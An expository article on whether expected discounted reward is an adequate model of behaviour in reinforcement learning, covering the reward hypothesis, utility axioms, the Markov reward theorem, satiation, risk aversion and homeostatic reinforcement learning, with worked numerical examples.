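# Is Expected Discounted Reward an Adequate Model of Behaviour? Satiation, Risk Aversion and Their Alternatives in Reinforcement Learning

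## Reward, return and the three preferences in dispute

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act. The agent may be a program, a robot or, in models from psychology, an animal or a person. After each action it receives a number, its reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In the standard model, the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of its future rewards. This is the average of the total reward over all possible futures, weighted by their probability, with later rewards counting for less in each total.

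Critics hold that this model leaves out three ordinary preferences: satiation, variance aversion and concern for the worst case. An animal that has eaten its fill stops working for food. An investor may accept a lower average profit in exchange for a steadier one. Someone planning a hospital's staffing may care more about the worst night than the average one.

### The standard model

Researchers usually write the model as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads to a next state and a reward, and a discount factor. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates it with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The process has two states, battery high and battery low. In either state the robot can search for cans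 or wait for someone to bring it one. When the battery is low, it can also recharge. Each can brings a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery may drain it, and then someone has to rescue the robot, which brings a reward of −3.

The chapter leaves the other quantities as letters, so the numbers here are illustrative. A search collects 2 cans on average and a wait collects 1. A search that starts with a high battery leaves it high half the time and low otherwise. A search that starts with a low battery succeeds half the time and otherwise ends in a rescue, with no cans collected and the battery recharged.

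"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The textbook treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the latest state and action. The robot therefore gets the same reward for its hundredth can as for its first, because its two states, "high" and "low", don't record how many cans it has collected.

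A policy is a rule that assigns an action (or probabilities of actions) to each state, such as "search when high, recharge when low". Each run of a policy yields a sequence of rewards, and the discounted sum of that sequence is the return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delay of ten steps cuts a reward's weight to about a third. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. Discounting also keeps an endless sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. For tasks that end, such as a game of chess, one can set $\gamma = 1$ and add the rewards undiscounted.

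Chance makes the return vary from run to run, and the standard model averages over that variation. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the expected return from there on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

Nobody has to list every possible future to compute this. The return from now equals the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step, so the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. This relation is the Bellman equation. For the robot that searches when high and recharges when low, it gives two equations in two unknowns:

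$$v(\text{high}) = 2 + 0.9\,[\,0.5\,v(\text{high}) + 0.5\,v(\text{low})\,], \qquad v(\text{low}) = 0.9\,v(\text{high})$$

The solution is a value of about 13.8 for a high battery and 12.4 for a low one. The standard agent recharges when its battery is low, because the value of starting with a high battery would fall to 11.8 if it waited instead and to 8.75 if it searched.

The calculation includes no dislike of danger, even though recharging looks prudent. The agent avoids the rescue only because −3 lowers the average. Two policies with the same expected return rank equally, even if one delivers nearly the same return on every run and the other's returns vary between very high and very low.

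### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Sutton proposed a far more general claim, the reward hypothesis. It equates pursuing "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" with maximising the "expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. A scalar is a single number, so on this view one number per step is enough to convey any goal. *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), a lecture slide deck, credits the wording both to Sutton in 2004 and to a 2017 lecture by the computer scientist Michael Littman.

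Sutton's original wording of the reward hypothesis refers to a cumulative sum, with no discount factor. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) interpret it broadly to include discounted sums, undiscounted totals and long-run averages. They also explain why the hypothesis matters. John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he was right, and if every goal is a matter of maximising expected reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building artificial intelligence. Bowling and colleagues distinguish the hypothesis, which is about what a goal is, from the later "reward is enough" thesis of Silver and colleagues (2021), which is about where intelligence and its associated abilities come from.

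In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) include the reward hypothesis but concede that it is hardly a dogma, since its purpose was to organise thinking about goals. They advise researchers to notice what is lost when a goal is written as a reward, which they think includes risk-sensitive objectives, but they do not ask the field to drop the hypothesis.

### What "adequate" can mean

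Whether expected discounted reward is an adequate model depends on what the model is used for, and people who argue about it often have different uses in mind.

One use of the model is to predict how animals and people choose. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* describes a conference session in which Sutton and the philosopher of mind Julia Haas took the hypothesis in this direction, discussing reward together with decision-making and moral cognition. Such predictions can be tested only if the researcher first fixes what counts as reward. If reward is grams of food, a rat that leaves free food in the dish is evidence against the model. If the researcher may decide afterwards that food brings a full rat no reward, the same behaviour fits the model, but the model did not predict it.

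Reward functions are also used to express goals, which raises the question of whether any reward function captures a given goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, point out that the answer depends on what "captures" means. A weak standard requires only that the reward make the desired policy optimal. This is nearly always possible. For instance, if the policy picks a single action in each state, the reward can be 1 for that action and 0 for all others. Their stronger standard requires expected return to rank all policies in the same order as the goal does. They prefer it because learning in a complicated environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank mediocre policies correctly. The stronger standard seems right for this dispute, because under the weak one the designer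 must already know the desired behaviour, and the reward only encodes it.

It also matters whose goal it is. Bowling and colleagues distinguish an agent's own preferences from those of a designer who wants a separate agent to pursue them.

The remaining use is design, where the question is whether expected return is the right objective to give a learning system. A well-defined reward can still be a bad one to give a learner. In Sutton and Barto's example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. Conversely, a designer might settle for expected return even when no reward expresses the goal exactly, because the Bellman equation makes expected return comparatively easy to compute and learn.

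### A gamble and three reasons to decline it

Skalse and Abate give a small example that is useful for all of these questions. One policy always achieves a return of 5. Another achieves 11 with probability one half and otherwise 0. The mean returns are 5 and 5.5, so the standard agent chooses the second policy, as it would if the 11 were replaced by any number above 10. Yet it is easy to imagine someone preferring the guaranteed 5.

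Economists usually explain such a choice with expected utility. An expected-utility agent applies a function $U$ to each possible outcome and maximises the average of the results, $\mathbb{E}[U(X)]$, where $X$ is the uncertain outcome. Expected return is the case in which $U$ leaves the return as it is. To model risk aversion, economists take $U$ to be concave, which means that each further unit adds no more utility than the unit before it. In symbols, for any outcomes $x$ and $y$ and any probability $p$,

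$$U(p\,x + (1-p)\,y) \;\geq\; p\,U(x) + (1-p)\,U(y)$$

The left side is the utility of getting the mean for sure, and the right side is the expected utility of the gamble. An agent with a concave utility function therefore never prefers a gamble to its mean, and it strictly prefers the mean if the curve bends between the two outcomes.

The certainty equivalent measures how risk-averse an agent is. It is the sure amount $c$ that the agent finds as good as the gamble, so that $U(c) = \mathbb{E}[U(X)]$. If $U(x) = \sqrt{x}$, the gamble has expected utility $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{11} \approx 1.66$, and squaring this gives a certainty equivalent of 2.75. This agent therefore prefers the sure 5 to the gamble. For the standard agent, the certainty equivalent is the mean, 5.5. Skalse and Abate make the same point with money, noting that most people would take 900,000 dollars for certain over an even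 chance of 2,000,000, partly because the larger sum is less than twice as good.

A square root is only one way to arrive at the 5. The three preferences in dispute lead to it in different ways, as a crude rule for each shows.

- Satiation: nothing above 5 is of any use, so an outcome of 11 counts as 5. The gamble is then an even chance of 5 or nothing, worth 2.5.
- Variance aversion: the agent dislikes the spread itself. Let it score each option by the mean minus 0.05 times the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The gamble's variance is 30.25, which gives a score of 3.99.
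- Worst case: the agent must avoid 0, and it judges each option by the lowest outcome that can occur. The gamble scores 0.

All three agents take the 5, so an observer who saw only this choice could not tell them apart. Changing one number at a time distinguishes them. The figures in brackets in the table are each agent's certainty equivalent for the gamble.

| Choice | Standard agent | Satiated at 5 | Variance-averse | Worst case |
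|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 5, or an even chance of 11 or 0 | gamble (5.5) | sure 5 (2.5) | sure 5 (3.99) | sure 5 (0) |
| The same, with the chance of 11 raised to 99% | gamble (10.89) | sure 5 (4.95) | gamble (10.83) | sure 5 (0) |
| The same as the first, with the sure amount cut to 1 | gamble (5.5) | gamble (2.5) | gamble (3.99) | sure 1 (0) |
| The same as the first, with the 0 raised to 6 | gamble (8.5) | indifferent (5 or more) | gamble (8.19) | gamble (6) |

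When the gamble is nearly certain to yield 11, most of its variance disappears and the variance-averse agent accepts it. The satiated agent still declines, since it has nothing to gain over the 5 and a 1% chance of losing it. When the sure amount drops to 1, the satiated agent can benefit from a larger reward, so it gambles, and only the worst-case agent declines. When the gamble can no longer yield less than 5, the worst-case agent accepts it and the satiated agent is indifferent. The weight of 0.05 on variance is arbitrary, but any weight between 0.017 and 0.148 produces the same choices.

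The satiated agent counts everything above 5 as 5. This rule is a concave utility function, so the agent is risk-averse in the sense that it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same mean, even though it does not dislike uncertainty itself. A single choice therefore may not reveal the motive behind it, which matters when predicting behaviour.

Suppose a firm is designing a thousand machines that will each face this gamble once, independently of the others, and that it cares only about their total return. If all of them gamble, the total has a mean of 5,500 and a standard deviation of about 174, and has about a 99.8% chance of exceeding the 5,000 they would get by all taking the safe option. The firm therefore has good reason to design the machines to maximise expected return, even if every one of its employees would take the 5. This reasoning fails if the returns can't be pooled, for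 instance because each one is the health of a different patient.

A designer can easily make the standard agent act as if satiated when there is only one outcome to reward. Giving an outcome of 11 a reward of 5 is enough to make the agent decline the gamble. The same method works for any utility function of a one-off outcome. It is harder to apply when the good arrives in instalments. If five cans are enough for the can-collecting robot, the sixth must bring a reward of 0, which is possible with a Markov reward only if the state includes a count. Skalse and Abate see the same difficulty in risk aversion generally, since whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already received.

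## The axioms that expected return requires

A designer may want a reward function whose expected return ranks all policies in the order a goal requires. Such a function exists if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy a set of conditions called axioms. Showing that the preferences violate one axiom therefore proves that no reward function will work. Testing reward functions one by one could never prove this, since the next one might work.

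Bowling and colleagues state their axioms for histories, which are finite sequences of transitions. A transition consists of an observation and the action that follows it. Since chance affects what happens, the agent also has to compare lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. $A \succsim B$ means the agent likes lottery $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $A \sim B$ means it is indifferent between them. The mixture $pA + (1-p)B$ yields $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise.

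### Four axioms and a utility function

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms for choice under uncertainty in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (second edition, 1947). Bowling and colleagues illustrate them with an apple, a banana and chocolate. Suppose the agent likes the apple best and the chocolate least.

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$. The agent may prefer the apple, prefer the banana or be indifferent, but it can't lack a view.
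- **Transitivity:** if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. An agent that prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate must prefer the apple to the chocolate.
- **Independence:** for any $C$ and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$. Imagine two coins with the same bias. Both yield chocolate on tails, but on heads one yields the apple and the other the banana. The agent must prefer the apple coin, whatever the bias.
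- **Continuity:** if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$ for some $p$. A coin that yields either the apple or the chocolate must, at some bias, be exactly as good as a certain banana.

Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, construct such a function from break-even points. If the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0, a certain banana that is as good as a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate has a utility of 0.7. Continuity guarantees that this break-even point exists. By independence, replacing the banana with the equivalent lottery inside a larger lottery does not change how good the larger lottery is, so the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted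 average of the utilities of its outcomes. The values 1 and 0 were arbitrary, so the preferences determine everything about $u$ except its zero and its unit, as with a temperature scale.

In reinforcement learning the outcomes are whole histories, so the axioms imply that each history has a utility, but the utility need not be a sum of rewards. If ten transitions are possible at every step, there are $10^{20}$ histories of 20 steps, and the axioms allow the utility of each to be unrelated to that of the others.

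Bowling and colleagues point out that one can always convert such a utility into rewards. Let the reward for transition $t$ after history $h$ be the amount by which $t$ changes the utility, $r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so the reward hypothesis is trivially true of any agent that satisfies the four axioms. But the axioms do not guarantee a Markov reward, because each reward may depend on the entire history and require a complete memory of it to compute.

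### Temporal $\gamma$-indifference

Bowling and colleagues call the additional axiom temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Write $t \cdot A$ for the lottery that begins with transition $t$ and continues with $A$. The axiom requires a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 for each transition. With the weight $w = 1/(1+\gamma(t))$, the agent must be indifferent between two mixtures, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$:

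$$w\,(t \cdot A) + (1-w)\,B \;\sim\; w\,(t \cdot B) + (1-w)\,A$$

The formula looks odd because it expresses the size of a preference using only comparisons between lotteries. Suppose an agent prefers $A$ to $B$ by as much as it prefers $C$ to $D$. Then $u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C)$, so the agent is indifferent between an even chance of $A$ or $D$ and an even chance of $B$ or $C$. Uneven chances can express that one preference is a multiple of another. The weights in the axiom mean that putting $t$ first multiplies the difference in utility between $A$ and $B$ by $\gamma(t)$, whatever $A$ and $B$ are.

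For example, let $t$ be an hour's wait, $A$ a feast and $B$ a snack. If $\gamma(t) = 1$, the agent values a fair coin flip between a delayed feast and an immediate snack as much as one between a delayed snack and an immediate feast. If $\gamma(t)$ is below 1, the agent prefers the second coin flip, where only the snack is delayed.

The recursive form of the return follows in three steps. First, replace both sides of the axiom by their expected utilities, divide by $w$ and collect the terms that begin with $t$ on the left. Since $(1-w)/w = \gamma(t)$, the result is

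$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

Next, let $B$ be the empty history and set its utility to 0, which is allowed because the zero of $u$ is arbitrary. Then $t \cdot B$ is simply $t$. Finally, define the reward $r(t)$ as the utility of $t$ alone. For any history $h$ in the place of $A$, this gives

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The argument also works in reverse, since any expected utility of this form satisfies the axiom. This is the Markov reward theorem: preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if such an $r$ and $\gamma$ exist. Applying the equation repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives

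$$u(t_1 t_2 t_3) = r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3)$$

If $\gamma(t)$ is the same for every transition, this is the usual return. The theorem is more general than the standard model because the discount factor can vary. A value of 1 throughout gives undiscounted totals, and a value of 0 at some transition ends an episode, since nothing afterwards counts. The preferences determine which of these applies. A single discount factor requires a further assumption, which Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) make in one version of the axiom in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses another version with a single constant, for probability distributions of returns.

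The equation can also be used to measure the discount factor $\gamma(t)$. Doing $t$ twice has utility $r(t) + \gamma(t)\,r(t)$, so the utilities of doing it once and twice are enough to calculate $\gamma(t)$, unless $r(t)$ is 0. Bowling and colleagues give a fast algorithm that sorts single and doubled transitions by preference, estimates their utilities from break-even points, and uses those utilities to compute the rewards and discount factors.

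All of this concerns finite histories, so comparing policies requires a further assumption. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, beyond some history length, the agent always likes the histories the first produces at least as much as those the second produces. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe this criterion as one natural choice among others.

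### Memorylessness and the earlier axioms

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already reached almost the same equation from an axiom that is easier to interpret. Memorylessness requires an agent to rank possible futures in the same way whatever has happened before. In symbols, for any past $\tau$ and any lotteries $L$ and $M$ that could follow it,

$$\tau \cdot L \succsim \tau \cdot M \quad\text{exactly when}\quad L \succsim M$$

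If a transition $t$ leaves the ranking of futures unchanged, then $u(t \cdot L)$ and $u(L)$ are two utility functions for the same preferences over $L$. Two such functions can differ only in their zero point and their unit, so $u(t \cdot L) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(L)$, where the multiplier $m(t)$ is positive.

Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to temporal $\gamma$-indifference if $\gamma(t)$ can be any positive number. The two axioms differ only in the multipliers they permit. Memorylessness allows values above 1, so a transition can magnify what follows. It excludes 0, the multiplier for a transition that ends an episode, because the agent then no longer ranks one future above another. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava and colleagues allow such endings by revising the axiom so that each transition must either preserve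 the ranking of all futures or make them all equally good.

To derive a plain sum of rewards, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need additivity, an axiom stronger than memorylessness. Additivity forces every multiplier to be 1. It also implies that an agent can improve each undecided part of a history separately and ignore the parts already fixed.

Even a simple goal can violate memorylessness. Suppose an agent passes through two states with the same two actions in each, and in the second state it should take whichever action it did not take in the first. The ranking of the actions then depends on the past, so no Markov reward can express it. The example comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) by Abel, Dabney and others, and Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to a violation of temporal $\gamma$-indifference. The 2021 paper also contains a general result, which Abel and Ho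 restate, that in any finite environment there is some division of the policies into good and bad that no Markov reward can express.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had taken a different starting point. Pitis objects that a bare history omits part of what matters. If an agent risked entering a dangerous region but happened to avoid it, the history doesn't show how the agent would have behaved there. The preferences in this framework are therefore over prospects, each of which combines a starting state with a policy for the future. Pitis assumes that they don't depend on the past and adds three axioms to the von Neumann–Morgenstern four:

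- Policies that produce exactly the same behaviour from a state are equally good there.
- The agent ranks plans in the same way just before and just after taking an action.
- What happens far enough in the future makes hardly any difference.

Under these assumptions, utility is again a reward plus a multiple of expected future utility. The multiplier depends on the state and action, and it can exceed 1 as long as the weight on future rewards still shrinks toward zero in the long run.

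Pitis also shows that a constant discount factor can fail for preferences that look perfectly reasonable. An agent walks forever along a cliff on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down to the next path but never climb back. The designer assigns these utilities:

| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 |
| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 |
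| Start high and jump down at each of the first two steps | 70 |
| The same, after one more step on the high path | 60 |
| Start in the middle and jump down at once | 80 |
| The same, after one more step on the middle path | 70 |

With a constant $\gamma$, a step along the high path must bring a reward of $60 - 70\gamma$, because adding that step before a plan worth 70 gives a plan worth 60. Similarly, a step along the middle path must bring $70 - 80\gamma$. Repeating a step forever multiplies its reward by $1/(1-\gamma)$. The middle path is then 10 better than the high path for every $\gamma$ below 1, but the designer wanted it to be 50 worse. Replacing the constant $\gamma$ with multipliers of 0.5 on the high path, 0.875 on the middle path and 0.9 elsewhere resolves the conflict.

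A constant discount factor still meets the weaker standard of making the right policy optimal. Pitis proves that for any $\gamma$ below 1 there is a reward function that gives the best policy its correct value. That reward function may rank inferior policies in the wrong order.

### Why capped meals break the fifth axiom

Even the simplest form of satiation conflicts with temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Let the utility of a history be the number of meals in it, up to a maximum of two. An agent that maximises the expected value of this utility satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

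Now suppose that $\gamma(\text{meal})$ exists. With a meal as the transition, the first step of the derivation above becomes

$$u(\text{meal} \cdot A) - u(\text{meal} \cdot B) = \gamma(\text{meal})\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

This must hold for every $A$ and $B$, and two pairs are enough for a contradiction.

Let $A$ be one meal and $B$ be no meals. Their utilities differ by 1. Adding a meal before each gives two meals and one meal, whose utilities also differ by 1, so $\gamma(\text{meal}) = 1$.

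Let $A$ be two meals and $B$ be one meal. Their utilities again differ by 1. Putting another meal in front of each gives three meals and two meals, which have the same utility, so $\gamma(\text{meal}) = 0$.

No Markov reward represents this agent, even with a variable discount factor, because $\gamma(\text{meal})$ would have to be both 1 and 0. With $\gamma(\text{meal}) = 1$, the agent would be indifferent between two meals for certain and an even chance of one or three, but it prefers the certain two, which have a utility of 2 against an expected 1.5. With $\gamma(\text{meal}) = 0$, it would be indifferent between one meal and two, but it prefers two. Multipliers above 1 don't help, and neither does the revised form of memorylessness, since a meal neither preserves the ranking of all futures nor makes them all equally good.

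This proof depends on the sharp cap. Suppose instead that each meal is worth half as much as the one before, so that one, two and three meals have utilities of 1, 1.5 and 1.75. This agent satisfies all five axioms, with $r(\text{meal}) = 1$ and $\gamma(\text{meal}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. It is also risk-averse about meals, since it prefers one meal for certain to an even chance of two or none, which has an expected utility of 0.75. So the axioms do not exclude risk aversion itself. But each meal also halves the value of everything that follows it, including water and shelter, and the agent is never satiated, because another meal always adds some utility.

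The proof also treats the third meal as the same transition as the first. Recording past meals in the state would make them different transitions. A later section examines this defence.

### Does reason require the axioms?

The Markov reward theorem identifies the goals that a reward can express, but it does not show that every sensible goal is one of them. Pitis explicitly declines to argue for the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, except for the requirement that nobody strictly prefer A to B and also B to A. Abel and Ho compare choosing axioms for goals with choosing rules of logic, where some logicians reject even the law of excluded middle. They leave open which axioms are right.

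Evidence that people break the axioms does not settle the matter either. Bowling and colleagues distinguish having a goal from pursuing it well, so a person's mistakes need not mean that their goal can't be expressed as reward. Pitis cites a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, which found little empirical support for discounted utility as a description of human behaviour, and answers that people are often irrational. This answer keeps the axioms as norms but gives them up as predictions, so they still need a justification that doesn't rest on what people do.

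#### Independence

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh offer such an argument for independence, in which the coin has landed but the agent hasn't seen it. If it landed tails, the agent gets chocolate whichever coin it chooses. If it landed heads, the apple coin is better. The apple coin is never worse and sometimes better, so it would be strange not to choose it.

Bowling and colleagues add that independence implies a principle they find much harder to reject: the best way to continue from some point should not change just because reaching that point has become certain. Goals that limit an average can violate both. Suppose a firm wants its delivery robot to earn as much as possible while breaking at most half a parcel a day on average. Each day, a careful plan earns 1 and breaks nothing, while a fast plan earns 3 and breaks one parcel. The fast plan exceeds the limit, so the firm prefers the careful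 one. Now suppose the robot works only on days when a coin lands heads. The fast plan then earns 1.5 a day on average and breaks half a parcel, which is within the limit, while the careful plan earns only 0.5, so the firm now prefers the fast plan. Once the coin lands heads, though, the fast plan will certainly break a parcel, and the firm prefers the careful plan again.

This is a serious problem for goals of that kind, but the coin argument assumes that the agent can judge each possible outcome independently of the others. Some apparently reasonable preferences violate that assumption. A parent with one treat and two children may not mind which child gets it, yet still prefer tossing a coin to picking one of them, because the toss is fair. Independence requires the parent to be indifferent between tossing and picking. A defender of the axiom can reply that getting the treat after a fair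 toss is a different outcome from just getting the treat. But if defenders can redescribe outcomes whenever a preference violates independence, the axiom no longer rules out any preferences.

Abel and colleagues object that independence excludes risk-sensitive goals, citing the choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, which a later section describes. The axiom's scope is also open to dispute. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies it only to randomness in the environment, not to randomness that the agent introduces, as the parent does with the coin. Many learning algorithms add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting unpredictably. This bonus violates the axioms if independence covers every kind of randomness, but follows from them if independence covers only randomness in the environment.

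#### Completeness

Abel and colleagues argue against completeness by drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who notes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Happiness and justice may be incomparable in this way, and so may a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Yet a reward function makes them comparable by giving each a number. Abel and colleagues also mention the economist Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 that completeness is too much to expect of the person who holds the preferences.

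Calling incomparable options equally good does not solve the problem. Someone who is indifferent between the walk and the breakfast must prefer the walk if it improves slightly, for example through better weather, but someone who finds the two incomparable may still be unable to choose.

The best defence of completeness is practical. An agent that can either walk or eat will do something, so its designer has to decide what. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh regard goals that leave such choices open as incomplete descriptions of preferences, which one can usually complete in more than one way. This is a good reason for a designer to accept the axiom, but it does not answer the objection about expressing goals, because the completed reward function will contain preferences that the designer never held.

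#### Continuity

Continuity may be the easiest of the axioms to give up. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. No gamble that risks this disaster can be exactly as good as a mediocre safe outcome, so continuity fails. Melvin Hausner had shown in 1954 that without continuity an agent still maximises expected utility, but the utility becomes a list of numbers. The agent compares the first numbers and uses later ones only to break ties. With a single kind of disaster, two numbers are enough: the probability of avoiding it and the expected utility if it is avoided.

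Shakerinava and colleagues prove that such an agent still has a deterministic optimal policy that depends only on the current state, provided it discounts the future in both numbers. They concede that the approach suits only goals that nobody is willing to trade off, which may be uncommon in practice. Such an agent would give up any amount of ordinary reward to reduce the probability of disaster from two in a billion to one in a billion.

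### Which preferences break which axioms

Satiation, variance aversion and concern for the worst case can each be expressed as a single score for every lottery, so all three satisfy completeness and transitivity. The dispute over incomparable goods is therefore a separate challenge to expected return. The three preferences differ in which of the other axioms they satisfy, and later sections give the remaining proofs.

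Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure of a variance penalty to its violation of temporal $\gamma$-indifference, and suggest adding information about the past to the state. This can make the desired policy optimal in their example, but the penalty also violates the independence axiom. Therefore no reward, even one that depends on the whole history, can reproduce its ranking of all lotteries.

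In the table, every score applies to the return, and the state holds no record of past rewards. The last two rows show different forms of concern for the worst case.

| How the agent scores a lottery | Independence | Continuity | Temporal $\gamma$-indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation: expected return, with each return capped at a maximum | holds | holds | fails |
| Variance aversion: mean minus a multiple of the variance | fails | holds | fails |
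| Worst case: lowest possible return | fails | fails | fails |
| Worst case: mean of the worst tenth of returns | fails | holds | fails |

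## Satiation: having enough of a good

Having enough of a good can mean that more of it has less value, no value or negative value. A thousand dollars matters less to a millionaire than to a student, but the millionaire would still take it. This is diminishing value rather than satiation, because every further unit still adds something.

When a good has a threshold, units beyond it add nothing. For example, a traveller with a ticket for tonight's train gains nothing from a second one. The economist Herbert Simon used the term satisficing for aiming at a good-enough level, the aspiration level, instead of the best attainable one.

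When a good has a set point, units beyond it do harm. The body keeps its temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow ranges, and going above a range can be as dangerous as falling below it.

The table shows how much four more units are worth under each of the three to an agent that already has 2, 8 or 10. The columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Units already held | Diminishing value (square root) | Threshold at 10 | Set point at 10 (squared distance) |
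|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 4 | 48 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0 | −16 |

An animal that leaves food in its dish may have reached either a threshold or a set point. To tell which, an experimenter has to test whether the animal would give something up to avoid eating more, or would turn down a large portion that it can't divide.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

The set-point column comes from a model in which reward depends on the state of the body. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) combines reinforcement learning with the psychologist Clark Hull's older theory that animals act to reduce their needs. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its internal conditions stable.

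The model describes the body by a list of levels $H = (h_1, h_2, \dots)$, such as glucose, water and temperature, each with a set point $h_i^*$. The drive $D$ measures how far the body is from its set points:

$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

The numbers $n$ and $m$ determine how steeply the drive rises with distance. If an outcome changes the body's levels by $K$, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

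$$r(H,K) = D(H) - D(H+K)$$

With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive for a single level is its squared distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 10. At level 2 the drive is 64, and four units of food lower it to 16, which gives a reward of 48. At level 8 the same food raises the level to 12, which is just as far from the set point, so the reward is 0. At level 10 it raises the drive from 0 to 16, which gives a reward of −16.

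More generally, $k$ units eaten at level $h$ bring a reward of $2k(10-h) - k^2$. The reward rises with portion size until the portion fills the gap, $10-h$, then falls, and becomes negative once the portion is more than twice the gap. Several earlier models multiplied portion size by the animal's deprivation. This amounts to keeping only the first term, so in them a bigger portion is always better for a hungry animal. Keramati and Gutkin propose testing the difference by offering large portions to animals that are only slightly hungry.

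Two needs can also interfere with each other. Suppose the animal at food level 2 also has a gap of 8 in water. Its drive is $\sqrt{8^4 + 8^4} \approx 90.5$, and four units of food lower it to $\sqrt{4^4 + 8^4} \approx 66.0$. The reward for the food is now about 24.5, roughly half of what it was without the thirst. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus and hunger inhibited sexual behaviour.

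The same formula makes the agent risk-averse about food, because the second four units are worth less than the first four. At level 2, a sure four units bring 48, while an even chance of eight units or none brings 32 on average. A later section covers the evidence on whether hungry animals really avoid such gambles.

### Why the timing of a meal matters

An agent with this reward can be an ordinary maximiser of discounted return. Write $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$. The return from the start is

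$$G_0 = (D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2(D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

Every drive after the first appears twice. $D_1$, for example, has a weight of −1 in the first bracket and $+\gamma$ in the second, which leaves $-(1-\gamma)$. Collecting the terms in this way gives

$$G_0 = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots)$$

Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point. It also holds for endless paths if the drive is bounded. The initial drive is fixed, so for any $\gamma$ below 1, maximising the return is the same as minimising the discounted sum of later drives. An animal therefore collects the most reward exactly when it keeps its body stable in this sense.

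If $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate drives cancel and the return is the initial drive minus the final one, so the path between them makes no difference. The following plans all begin at level 2, with a drive of 64, and finish at the set point.

| Plan | Levels | Return, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Return, $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat eight units at once | 2, 10 | 64 | 64 |
| Eat four units, then four more | 2, 6, 10 | 62.4 | 64 |
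| Eat sixteen units, then burn off eight | 2, 18, 10 | 57.6 | 64 |
| Starve for a step, then eat ten units | 2, 0, 10 | 54 | 64 |

Without discounting, the agent is indifferent between eating right away and starving first, even if level 0 would kill a real animal. Keramati and Gutkin take this to explain why animals discount, since discounting leads them to the set point by the shortest route.

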